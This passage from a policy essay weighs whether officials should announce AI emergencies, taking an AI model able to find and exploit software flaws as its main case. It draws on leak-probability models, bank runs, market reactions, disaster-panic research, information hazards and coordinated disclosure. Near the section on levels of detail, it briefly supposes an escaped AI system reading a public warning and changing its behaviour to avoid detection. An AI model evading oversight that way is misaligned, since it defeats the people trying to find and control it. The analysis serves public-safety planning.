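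Small banks also missed out. An opinion piece in American Banker argued that about 50 organisations cannot represent a financial system with thousands of community banks, credit unions and payment companies, and that leaving them out makes them targets. This is a good point, because an attacker who cannot get into a large bank can try a weaker institution connected to it. According to GARP, an association of risk managers, a vice chair of the Federal Reserve acknowledged that banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access. The small banks' trade group, ICBA, had to approach Glasswing members, the Treasury and the White House itself.

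Someone also needs to check that banks act on a private warning. According to a letter to Bessent posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the number of bank examiners had fallen sharply and regulators were losing powers they used against unsafe cyber practices.

Power, water and health care were poorly represented in the first group, as Anthropic acknowledged when it added about 150 organisations in June. Soon after the launch, Kertai and Castro's *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* had called for this kind of expansion. It also called for Congress to provide $500 million in matching credits, since state and local governments often cannot afford such defences. California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, seems to have depended on public sources. Its bulletin for organisations in the state, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), cited open reporting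 and gave the launch date as 14 April, a week after the actual date.

Foreign defenders waited longest. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have access to Mythos, partly to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Reuters' sources expected European banks to get access within days or weeks. Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that big British banks still had no date for access in mid-July, and that the few banks in Britain with access were mainly branches of American ones. By then the delay was partly due to US restrictions.

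Frank Elderson, a senior supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), admitted that euro area banks had no access to the model but called this "no excuse for inertia", Startmag reported. On 7 July the ECB asked the banks it supervises for plans to deal with AI-enabled attacks, due by 31 October, according to Linklaters (2026). Banks could do much of the necessary work, such as installing software fixes faster, without the model. They only needed to know that such models existed, which had been public since April.

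### Why secrets leak as more people learn them

Warning more defenders makes a leak more likely. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how much more likely. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing would have come to light long ago, but his model applies to any secret that a group is trying to keep. It gives the probability L that the secret is out after t years:

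L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

N is the number of people who know, and p is each person's chance of giving the secret away in a year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses that figure as the yearly rate of leaks, and the exponential converts the rate into a probability over t years. His original formula was wrong for groups whose size changes, because it multiplied the latest rate by the whole period. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) adds up the rate over time instead. For a group of constant size, the two versions are the same.

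Suppose 5,000 people know a secret and each has a 4 in a million chance of revealing it in a given year. The probability of exposure is then about 2% within a year and about 18% within ten years. On these numbers, a government could warn several thousand people about a dangerous model and expect to keep the secret for as long as it needed.

Grimes based his estimate of how often people leak secrets on PRISM, the NSA surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 after about six years. He assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about it and that the probability of a leak had reached at least one half by then. Most of the staff surely did not know, so his estimate was deliberately low. The same method gave a rate 60 times as high for a scandal over the FBI's forensic laboratory, which involved 500 people. At that rate, 5,000 people would have a roughly even chance of keeping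 a secret for a year.

One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the values "completely unsupportable", and they are certainly rough. Grimes also admitted he could study only secrets that had come out, which might make people look less discreet than they are.

News of the bank meeting leaked within two days. If 100 people knew about the meeting, counting executives, officials and their assistants, the chance of a leak that soon is about 1 in 450,000 under the model with p at 4 in a million.

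Even with a larger p, the model is useless for a period of days. Grimes defines the yearly rate of leaks as a probability, so it cannot exceed 1 even if every person were certain to talk within a year. The chance of a leak in two days would then be at most 0.55%, however many people knew. He kept the same definition in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The limit of 1 does little harm when the question is whether a secret could last for decades.

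A simple fix is to make the expected number of leaks proportional to the number of people. For the bank meeting to have even a 50% chance of leaking within two days, each person would then have to leak about 1.3 times a year, more than 300,000 times the PRISM figure. One meeting is not enough to establish a reliable rate, and meetings that never leak do not make the news. But even if this estimate were a thousand times too high, the PRISM figure would still be far too low for an urgent warning.

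An NSA employee who revealed PRISM risked prison, and the programme worked only if nobody noticed it. The bankers, by contrast, had to act on their warning by telling their security staff, who had to change what the bank was doing, and nobody has suggested that repeating the warning was a crime. Several of the best-known people in American finance had also gone to the Treasury at short notice on the day Anthropic announced a dangerous AI model, so a reporter would have known what to ask. Grimes's model leaves out discovery by outsiders.

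The number of recipients also matters more for an AI warning than for a spy programme. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If officials told one person at each of 200,000 organisations, the chance of a leak within a year would be 42% under the model, even using the PRISM figure. Officials who warn more than a handful of companies should expect the warning to become public within days, and should prepare an explanation before sending it.

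### The nuclear weapon report of October 2001

Some urgent secrets do hold. In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, a source code-named Dragonfire claimed that terrorists had obtained a 10-kiloton nuclear weapon from Russia and planned to smuggle it into New York. According to Time, a Russian general believed his forces were missing a weapon of that size. The White House told a small number of agencies, including the Energy Department's nuclear search team. It did not tell New York, to avoid a panic, and neither Mayor Rudolph Giuliani nor senior FBI officials knew.

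After weeks of investigation, officials concluded that the report was false. The public learned of the report the following March, when Time published the story. The secret had held for about five months, longer than the emergency itself. Few people knew it, and officials took no measures that New Yorkers would have noticed. Mcfadden, in *Tip on Nuclear Attack Risk was Kept from New Yorkers*, quotes Bernard Kerik, the city's police commissioner at the time of the threat, who called the decision to withhold the information "appalling".

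Officials defended their silence by saying that the source had never been credible. They told CNN that two or three more worrying reports had arrived in the same week, and that a mayor who received every such report would have had time for little else (*New York Angered Over Terrorist Intelligence Gap*, 2002). This defence has some merit, since people in a city would soon ignore constant false alarms. But Time described the source's reliability as "undetermined", and officials took the report seriously enough to look for the bomb. According to ArtsJournal's (2004) summary of an account by the political scientist Graham Allison, President Bush also sent Vice President Dick Cheney out of Washington in case the weapon exploded there instead.

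If the report had been true, a bomb in lower Manhattan would have killed about 100,000 people and exposed 700,000 more to radiation, according to Time. Telling the city might not have prevented it. Giuliani said there might have been nothing to do "except hope and pray", although he also thought that local police can sometimes see things in a report that officials in Washington miss. His successor, Michael Bloomberg, believed the city should have been told, but pointed out that sending everyone to the bridges and tunnels would have been dangerous too. Pyle's *Giuliani* reports both men's comments.

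Suppose help from the city's police would have raised the chance of finding a real bomb by only five percentage points. If there was a bomb, that help would have saved an average of 5,000 lives. If officials thought there was a 1% chance the report was true, the expected benefit of telling the police was 50 lives, before counting any preparations by hospitals and the fire department. An evacuation might have done more harm than that. Calling the mayor and the police commissioner would have done very little harm, since telling two more people would hardly have changed the chance of a leak.

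Avoiding panic was therefore a poor reason to keep the threat from the two officials best placed to help, though it was a reason not to tell eight million people. A sensible rule would have been to warn the city's police commissioner whenever a threat was serious enough for a federal team to search the city for a bomb. CISA's two-month wait for Mythos was a milder version of the same mistake. Fear of panic cannot explain that wait, because the model's existence was already public.

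## Whether an announcement causes panic

Officials kept the 2001 nuclear report from New York partly because they feared a panic, and they may hesitate to announce an AI emergency for the same reason. People use "panic" to describe three kinds of events. In a repricing, investors learn something true and pay less for shares of the companies it harms. In a run, people rush to withdraw money or buy supplies because they expect others to do so, and the rush causes the shortage they feared. In public disorder, frightened people lose self-control and flee or fight. The risk of a run is the best reason to stay silent, though usually only for a short time. Repricing is a poor reason, and disorder is much rarer than officials tend to assume.

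### How a run works

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). A bank lets people withdraw their deposits at any time but invests the money for longer periods. This usually works because few depositors need their money on the same day, but even a sound bank cannot pay everyone at once.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $100 in a bank. The bank invests the money, and every $100 becomes $150 after two years, but the bank gets back only $100 if it ends the investment after one. It promises $110 to anyone who withdraws after one year, and 20 people will need their money then. It pays them $2,200, and the remaining $7,800 grows to $11,700. The 80 people who waited get about $146 each, so anyone who can wait is better off waiting.

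Now suppose all 100 people ask for their money after one year. The bank has $10,000, which is enough to pay 90 of them in full. One more gets $100 and the last nine get nothing. More generally, if n people withdraw early, each person who waits gets

1.5 × (10,000 − 110n) ÷ (100 − n)

dollars. That falls below $110 once n reaches 73. A depositor who expects 30 withdrawals should therefore wait, while one who expects 80 should hurry to the front of the queue. Either expectation comes true if enough people share it, although the bank's investments are equally good in both cases.

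A public announcement can change what depositors expect of one another, because each knows that the others have heard it too. Diamond and Dybvig's list of possible triggers for a run includes a negative government forecast. A confidential call to a bank's head of security has no such effect unless it leaks. But their model does not predict how likely a run is after any particular announcement, and real runs tend to hit banks that people already have some reason to doubt. Silicon Valley Bank announced on 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on federal insurance, and its customers withdrew $42 billion the next day.

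Diamond and Dybvig's remedy was deposit insurance, since a depositor who is certain to be repaid has no need to hurry.

### Which AI emergencies could cause one

A threat to bank payment systems is the most likely cause of panic. Deposit insurance only partly protects against it, because it replaces money that depositors lose when a bank fails but doesn't guarantee that their cards will keep working. Someone who hears that an AI model can break into banks could sensibly take out a week's cash, and if everyone did, cash machines would run out. Companies with large uninsured balances could move them within minutes to a bank they think is safer.

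In *Cyber Runs* (2019), Darrell Duffie and Joshua Younger estimated that twelve of the most important US financial institutions had enough liquid assets to survive a severe run by their large creditors after a cyberattack. But those assets are of little immediate use if the attack has stopped the bank from making payments. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated in 2020 that an attack which stopped one of the five most active US banks from making payments would seriously affect 38% of the banking network on average.

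Panic can also cause a run on goods. After a ransomware attack closed the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, drivers on the US east coast rushed to fill their tanks, and more than 10,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, including some in parts of Florida that the pipeline does not supply. People could empty pharmacies in the same way if they heard that someone had used an AI model to design a pathogen, and a loss of control could start a rush for cash and fuel if people expected networks to go down. The theft of a model's weights or a breakthrough abroad gives the public nothing obvious to withdraw or hoard, so an announcement about either would mostly move share prices.

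The leak of the April 2026 meeting between the Treasury secretary and bank chiefs could have triggered a bank run, but none followed. Officials had not suggested that any bank was about to fail or that payments would stop. A warning that named one bank, or gave a date for an attack, would be much more dangerous.

### Share prices after the Mythos leak and the planned announcement

Share prices react to AI news even when there is no emergency. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied releases of frontier models between January 2024 and April 2026. They measured each company's exposure by how closely its share price moved with growth in AI use. Over five days around a release, the most exposed companies did 1.7% better than the least exposed. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices cut the difference to 0.9%, with weaker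 statistical support. Investors were revising their guesses about who would gain or lose from AI, which is a normal function of markets.

Investors heard about Claude Mythos twice, once by accident and once by plan, which allows a rough comparison. In late March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly left a draft blog post publicly accessible. Fortune reported on the draft, which described a model far ahead of any other in hacking ability. On 27 March shares in seven cybersecurity companies, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, fell by between 5% and 11%, according to *Anthropic is giving companies … access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors worried that capable AI models would reduce demand for ordinary security products, as they already had in February, when Anthropic launched a security tool.

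Anthropic made its planned announcement on 7 April, with a programme for defenders and a list of well-known partners. Cybersecurity shares fell again two days later. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports that Zscaler closed down 11.4%, CrowdStrike 7.5%, SentinelOne 5.4% and Palo Alto Networks 3.9%. Reuters' *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026), written before the close, reports slightly smaller falls for some of them and a 2.6% drop in an index of software companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell even though they were launch partners in Anthropic's programme.

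The planned announcement therefore did not cause an obviously smaller fall than the accident. But the comparison is weak evidence. Investors had known about the model for almost two weeks by 9 April, so the second fall came on top of whatever they had already priced in. A brokerage had downgraded Zscaler, and Reuters also cited a fragile truce between the United States and Iran and worries about lending to software companies. Bloomberg reported the bank chiefs' meeting the same day. Still, the broader share indexes rose on 9 April, so investors were selling a particular group of companies rather than shares in general.

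Investors may also have misjudged which companies the news would hurt. After the March leak, two analysts told Bloomberg that investors had drawn the wrong conclusion, and one argued that a real threat would increase the need for cybersecurity experts (PYMNTS, *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks*, 2026). The largest companies soon recovered. In May CrowdStrike rose 64% and Palo Alto Networks 57%, the best month ever for each, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). But Zscaler fell 32% in one day that month after a weak sales forecast, and more than a third of the 30 companies in a cybersecurity fund were still down for the year. Investors were therefore probably right to fear for some companies, but feared for too many. If an official had hidden the news to protect the sector, they would have spared its biggest companies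 a loss that those companies recovered within two months.

### Two Chinese models and a call to slow down

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares how markets reacted to two Chinese models that came close to the best American ones, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The figures show the change between the first and last closing prices in each period.

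| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | no figure | −35.1% |

The overall falls were almost identical, but different firms took the losses. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, so investors concluded that the industry might need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost the most. Kimi K3 was priced like a leading model and threatened companies selling similar models, particularly Chinese ones with no other large business. A government that announced an AI emergency could similarly learn little from the overall market reaction about who was losing money.

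Taboga warns that these figures are not estimates of what the releases caused. Companies were publishing their earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also revaluing chipmakers while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. These events could have enlarged the effect of a release or hidden part of it, so the falls aren't an upper limit on that effect. The effect of an announcement is also hard to measure on the day itself. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but prices mostly moved between the 24th and the 27th, once people had seen early adoption figures and outside analyses.

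A public warning from the AI industry had a smaller effect. On Saturday, 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safety measures and a slowdown in AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and others backed him. The following Monday, the S&P 500 fell 0.5%, the Nasdaq Composite 0.6% and Nvidia 3.4%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

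Shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had risen that morning. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), the analyst Gil Luria explains that a slowdown would let such companies stop building data centres and profit from the ones they have. Luria also doubted that the slowdown would happen, so the small fall may reflect investors' disbelief more than their calm. Even that small fall is hard to attribute to any one cause, because oil had passed $108 a barrel and investors were expecting higher interest rates. For comparison, the Nasdaq fell 5.28% on 20 November 2026, according to AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

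None of these events was a government declaration. The closest case is the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, which became public on the evening of Friday 12 June. On what was apparently the next trading day, US shares rose sharply and an index of chipmakers gained about 5.5% to reach a record (Randewich 2026, *Live Markets*). Other news surely caused the gains, but the sudden loss of a leading AI model did not start a general sell-off.

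A declaration might frighten investors more, because it would carry official authority and could bring new powers over companies. The Covid-19 emergency shows how hard it would be to measure this effect. President Trump declared it on Friday 13 March 2020, and the S&P 500 rose 9.3% that day. On Monday it fell 12%, although the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates almost to zero over the weekend. Investors were reacting to the virus and to everything the authorities were doing about it, so nobody can isolate the effect of the declaration.

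### The Bank of England's secret loans

Central bankers have the best practical case for hiding bad news. In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers queued outside the branches the next day. The support was meant to keep the bank going, but depositors took the news as a sign that it was in trouble. It was sensible to withdraw money quickly, because British deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. The queues shrank after the government guaranteed the deposits.

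A year later the Bank of England kept its help secret. In October 2008 it began lending to HBOS and the Royal Bank of Scotland, two of the country's largest banks, and the loans reached £61.6 billion on 17 October. Both banks had repaid them by mid-January 2009. Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, disclosed the loans to a parliamentary committee in November 2009, and no run followed.

It is hard to argue that King should have announced the loans at the time. An announcement could have caused queues like Northern Rock's at two much larger banks, in the worst weeks of a global financial crisis. Keeping the loans secret gave ministers time to arrange, and then announce, £37 billion of new capital for these banks and Lloyds TSB.

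Secrecy would seldom suit an AI emergency so well. The danger then was a shortage of cash, which the Bank of England could supply by itself, and depositors could do nothing to help. If officials learn that an AI model can break into payment software, lending money won't repair the software, and thousands of people may have to install updates. Secrecy is more reasonable when one bank has a flaw that its own engineers can fix over a weekend. Announcing the flaw before it is fixed could start a run and would help an attacker.

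Secrecy had drawbacks even in 2008. Lloyds TSB's shareholders approved its purchase of HBOS that November without knowing about the emergency loans, and about 5,800 of them later sued. In 2019 a High Court judge found that the directors should have disclosed the loans, but rejected the claim because the shareholders had not proved that disclosure would have stopped the deal.

### What secrecy costs investors

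Hiding a finding from investors can change who bears the loss it revealed, but does not remove the loss. Suppose a software company is worth $50 billion and its shares will fall 8%, or $4 billion in total, when people learn about a serious flaw in its main product. If officials wait a month to disclose it, people who buy shares during that month take on part of the loss from the sellers, with no chance to know about the flaw.

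Some of the people selling shares might know about a classified determination. American law forbids officials and members of Congress to trade on confidential information from their work, but investigators can rarely prove why someone sold. In February 2020 Senator Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.7 million shortly before Covid-19 brought the market down. He said he had relied on public news, and prosecutors closed the case without charging him. A private warning about an AI model would reach many more people with brokerage accounts, and it would often point to particular companies whose shares they could sell.

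Silence also encourages rumours. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour depends on the importance of a subject multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence, so there is no rumour if either is zero. Later research supports the role of ambiguity better than that of importance. Officials cannot make an AI emergency unimportant, but they can reduce ambiguity by saying which banks or products are not affected. That is difficult if the government has not acknowledged the emergency.

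When a secret comes out, investors learn about the danger and the concealment at the same time. They then wonder what else officials are hiding, so they may sell shares in companies that have no problem. Depositors could reason the same way about banks. The discovery can therefore cause a larger shock than the original news would have. But King's disclosure was received quietly, which shows that this need not happen if the danger has passed.

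In May 2009, when American banks were still weak, regulators published stress tests that estimated how each of the 19 largest would cope with a deeper recession. The tests found that ten banks needed about $75 billion more capital between them, but no run followed. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the New York Fed found that investors had already largely worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. The Treasury had also promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it elsewhere. That promise probably explains much of the difference from Northern Rock, where people heard the bad news several days before the guarantee.

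### Disorder among the public

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli found that panic is rare in disasters. He began interviewing survivors around 1950 and spent decades studying how people behave in fires, floods and explosions. *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) defines panic as acute fear and loss of self-control, followed by flight in which people ignore others and stop thinking clearly. It tends to happen when people believe they may soon be trapped, see their way out closing, and feel that nobody will help them. Far more often, survivors look for their families, help strangers and ask what is going on. On 11 September 2001, about 99% of the people below the floors that the aircraft hit in the World Trade Center got out, mostly in good order.

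Officials commonly expect more public panic than occurs. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess, in *Elites and Panic* (2008), argued that people in authority fear public panic, sometimes cause it, and sometimes panic themselves. They drew partly on their own research into the American anthrax attacks of 2001. The players in RAND's AI exercises who first wanted to prevent a public panic were following a well-documented pattern. Officials who expect panic may withhold information that would let people protect themselves.

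Quarantelli's definition of panic is narrow, however. It excludes a calm person who withdraws $5,000 because the neighbours are doing the same, so the finding that panic is rare does not show that bank runs are rare. Officials can take some comfort from Quarantelli about the risk of riots, but Diamond and Dybvig are more relevant to the risk of mass withdrawals.

The false missile alert in Hawaii is the closest thing to an experiment on sudden, terrifying official news. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of the state's emergency agency mistakenly sent a message to mobile phones saying that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should seek shelter immediately and that this was not a drill. Officials knew within a few minutes that there was no missile, but they had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one.

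People were frightened, and some drove dangerously or lowered children into storm drains, but there was no mass disorder. Sarah DeYoung, Jeannette Sutton and colleagues (2019) surveyed people who had received the alert. Many had looked for confirmation and contacted relatives, and often they did not know where to shelter. Bhavini Murthy and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (2019) analysed 14,530 tweets. During the alert, people mainly tried to understand the message, check it and pass it on. After the correction, they complained that they had not known what to do, and some said they no longer trusted the authorities. Nickolas Jones and Roxane Silver (2020) found that anxiety on Twitter rose throughout the alert, and that people who had seemed calm beforehand took longest to recover.

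These studies have limits. Tweets come from people who had time to tweet, and a survey depends on memory. The emergency lasted only 38 minutes, and no missile landed.

### A threat with no obvious protective action

Most of this research concerns dangers that people can see or at least imagine. A family that hears a flood warning knows to go uphill, but if it heard that an AI system had escaped its developer's control, it would have nowhere in particular to go and could not tell whether the danger was near or when it would end. Under Quarantelli's conditions, blind flight seems less likely in this case because there is no escape route about to close. Those conditions are much less useful for predicting what people would do over several weeks of uncertainty.

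Radiation is a better comparison than a flood, since people can't see it and few understand it. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. His advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left from within 15 miles, after two days of confused and contradictory statements. They left in an orderly way. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. About 112,000 people came to be checked for radiation, and 249 of them were contaminated. This was not a stampede, but 450 checks for every real case can overwhelm a health service. An AI announcement could similarly overwhelm banks' telephone lines, or the few specialists who can tell whether a hospital's network is safe.

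An announcement might also lead to inaction. The communication researcher Kim Witte argued in 1992 that people who are frightened by a message protect themselves if they believe they can. If they feel helpless, they tend to manage the fear instead, by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. An announcement that AI has created an emergency might therefore leave most people doing nothing, while a minority emptied cash machines, if it didn't include advice on what to do.

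Officials could give people something useful to do even when the threat is unfamiliar. In November 2024 the Swedish government began sending a booklet on crises and war to more than five million households. It covers cyberattacks and advises people to keep enough cash at home for at least a week. People can withdraw that cash in an ordinary month without causing harm, and if most households have it before a warning about payment systems, far fewer will need a cash machine on the same afternoon.

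## What an announcement reveals about dangerous capabilities

Criminals and hostile governments read public warnings too. When an announcement leads a hospital to prepare for a software update, attackers who read it also learn that the software has a flaw. How much they learn depends mainly on how detailed the announcement is, so officials can often reduce the danger by announcing the emergency but leaving out details.

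### Data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues ways that true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough to create a hazard, because the reader then knows that it is worth trying to find out how.

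An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. An attacker has to choose among many ways to do harm, and a government that announces which weakness worries it most makes that choice easier. Bostrom points out that the better defenders become at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

Clumsy secrecy can also attract attention, because an enemy who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example of a failed ban is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to suppress it. He does not estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of publishing, so showing that a statement is an information hazard doesn't settle whether officials should make it.

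Withholding data can work even when the idea is widely known. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites an example from 1940, when American scientists held back measurements showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and relied on heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Physicists everywhere already knew about fission, but withholding this one result may have made a large difference.

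### One warning at four levels of detail

Suppose officials learn that an AI model can break into widely used software through flaws the software makers have not yet fixed. They could write the announcement in four ways, each adding to the one before.

| Announcement | What an attacker gains | What a defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| "There is an AI emergency." | A reason to look for clues | Very little, except ask for advice |
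| "An AI model can find and exploit serious flaws in common software." | Confirmation that this is possible, and a reason to try other models | Restrict access, check backups, prepare to install updates |
| "The flaws are in this type of software. Repairs will be ready on Tuesday." | A much smaller area to search, and a deadline | Find and isolate the affected systems, and have staff ready on Tuesday |
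| A full technical account | A method of attack, or most of one | Software makers can write repairs, and security firms can look for attacks |

The one-sentence announcement is safe but nearly useless, and would probably cause the most confusion. Saying what the model can do creates an idea hazard, but gives every organisation something to act on. Naming the type of software directs attackers' attention to it, so officials should probably wait until the repairs are almost ready. The technical account is a data hazard, and officials can send it privately to the few defenders who need it.

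In some other emergencies, even a general warning can do harm. If the safeguards of a model with public weights have failed, for example, the warning can prompt people to look for how to get around them.

If an AI system has escaped its developer's control, publishing a technical description of how to recognise it would help network operators a lot and be of little use to criminals. But if the system has internet access, it might read the announcement and change its behaviour to avoid detection.

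### How researchers disclose software flaws

Security researchers deal with a similar problem through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, with enough detail to reproduce it. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a fix, and the researcher publishes the details after users have had time to install it. If many companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator can arrange for the companies to release their fixes together.

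Researchers who report a flaw privately usually set a deadline, because the software's maker may otherwise be in no hurry to fix it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a repair by then, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team allows only seven days for a repair, because secrecy then hides the flaw more from victims than from attackers.

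In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw to the vendor, which product the flaw affects and when the deadline expires. It describes the flaw itself only later. People who install updates therefore know to expect one, and attackers learn only which product is affected.

A well-managed secret of this kind can last for months. In June 2017 researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that affected most modern computers. The companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. But outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system's public code and began to guess the reason, so the announcement came six days early.

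*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that Anthropic used coordinated disclosure for the unrepaired flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The disclosure dealt with those flaws, but not with the model's ability to find more.

A software maker can normally fix a flaw in its product. There may be no fix for a model's ability to find such flaws or to help someone design a pathogen. The developer can delay the model or add safeguards, but another company's model may soon be able to do the same thing. If the weights are already public, the developer can do little. The system that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for reporting dangerous abilities has the same limit, because a coordinator can pass on a warning but may have no fix to offer.

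Deadlines are also harder to set. A researcher who reports a flaw waits for the maker to fix it, whereas officials who know of a dangerous ability wait for defenders to prepare and hope that no other model gains it first. A fixed 90-day deadline would be too long if a second model appeared after 30 days, and too short if DNA suppliers needed a year to improve their screening.

### The H5N1 papers

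In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his Dutch team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Flu researchers often use ferrets to study how a virus might spread among people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, had obtained similar results.

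*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the press covered the story heavily. By the time anyone proposed withholding part of the research, the idea was already public, and only the specific mutations and methods could still be kept back.

The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. In December all 23 members advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish them without the details that would let someone recreate the viruses. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The journals agreed anyway, though *Science* wanted a written government plan for giving the missing details to scientists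 who needed them. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also paused this kind of research, at first for 60 days and eventually for a year.

Officials never found a workable way to share the details. In *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), board member Ken Berns said there was no good international mechanism and no agency willing to take on the job. In February 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting, 22 experts from 11 countries called for full publication.

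In March the board reversed its position and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data and methods after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that new evidence suggested the mutations did not make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority also thought knowing the specific mutations could help health workers watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters believed Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They doubted that health workers could benefit soon, because existing surveillance was too weak to catch a dangerous strain before it spread.

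The US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, according to The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers Says US Govt*. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing, and it granted one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. There is no public evidence that anyone has used either paper to cause harm, but the original worry may still have been reasonable.

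*Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) argues that the danger of publishing was exaggerated, because reading a paper rarely enables a stranger to repeat a difficult experiment. In a different project it examines, two researchers carried out the same procedure side by side with the same chemicals, and the expert got 2,000 successful results while her colleague got 20. The paper also criticises the board that reviewed the research for interviewing the lead scientists but not the people who had done the laboratory work and knew best how hard it was.

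This argument works well for laboratory biology but less well for AI. Anyone can copy an attack program exactly, without laboratory skill. An AI model might also help a novice solve the practical problems that published methods leave out. The H5N1 dispute suggests that officials who plan to withhold technical details from the public should first decide who may see those details and which agency will pass them on.

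### The hydrogen bomb article

The scientific journals cooperated with the government in 2011, but *The Progressive*, a left-wing American magazine, had refused to in 1979. It had commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. Morland put together an account of how the hydrogen bomb works and said all of it came from public sources. The magazine sent the article to the Energy Department to check its accuracy.

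The department replied that some passages were secret by law and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine decided to publish anyway, the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a longer-lasting injunction on 26 March.

Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. He accepted that parts of the article were already public but found that no public source correctly described the design. He added that an expert could get more from public information than other people could, as the physicist G. I. Taylor did when he calculated the power of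 the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

His main argument was that wrongly allowing the article might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could reverse. Wrongly stopping it would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake.

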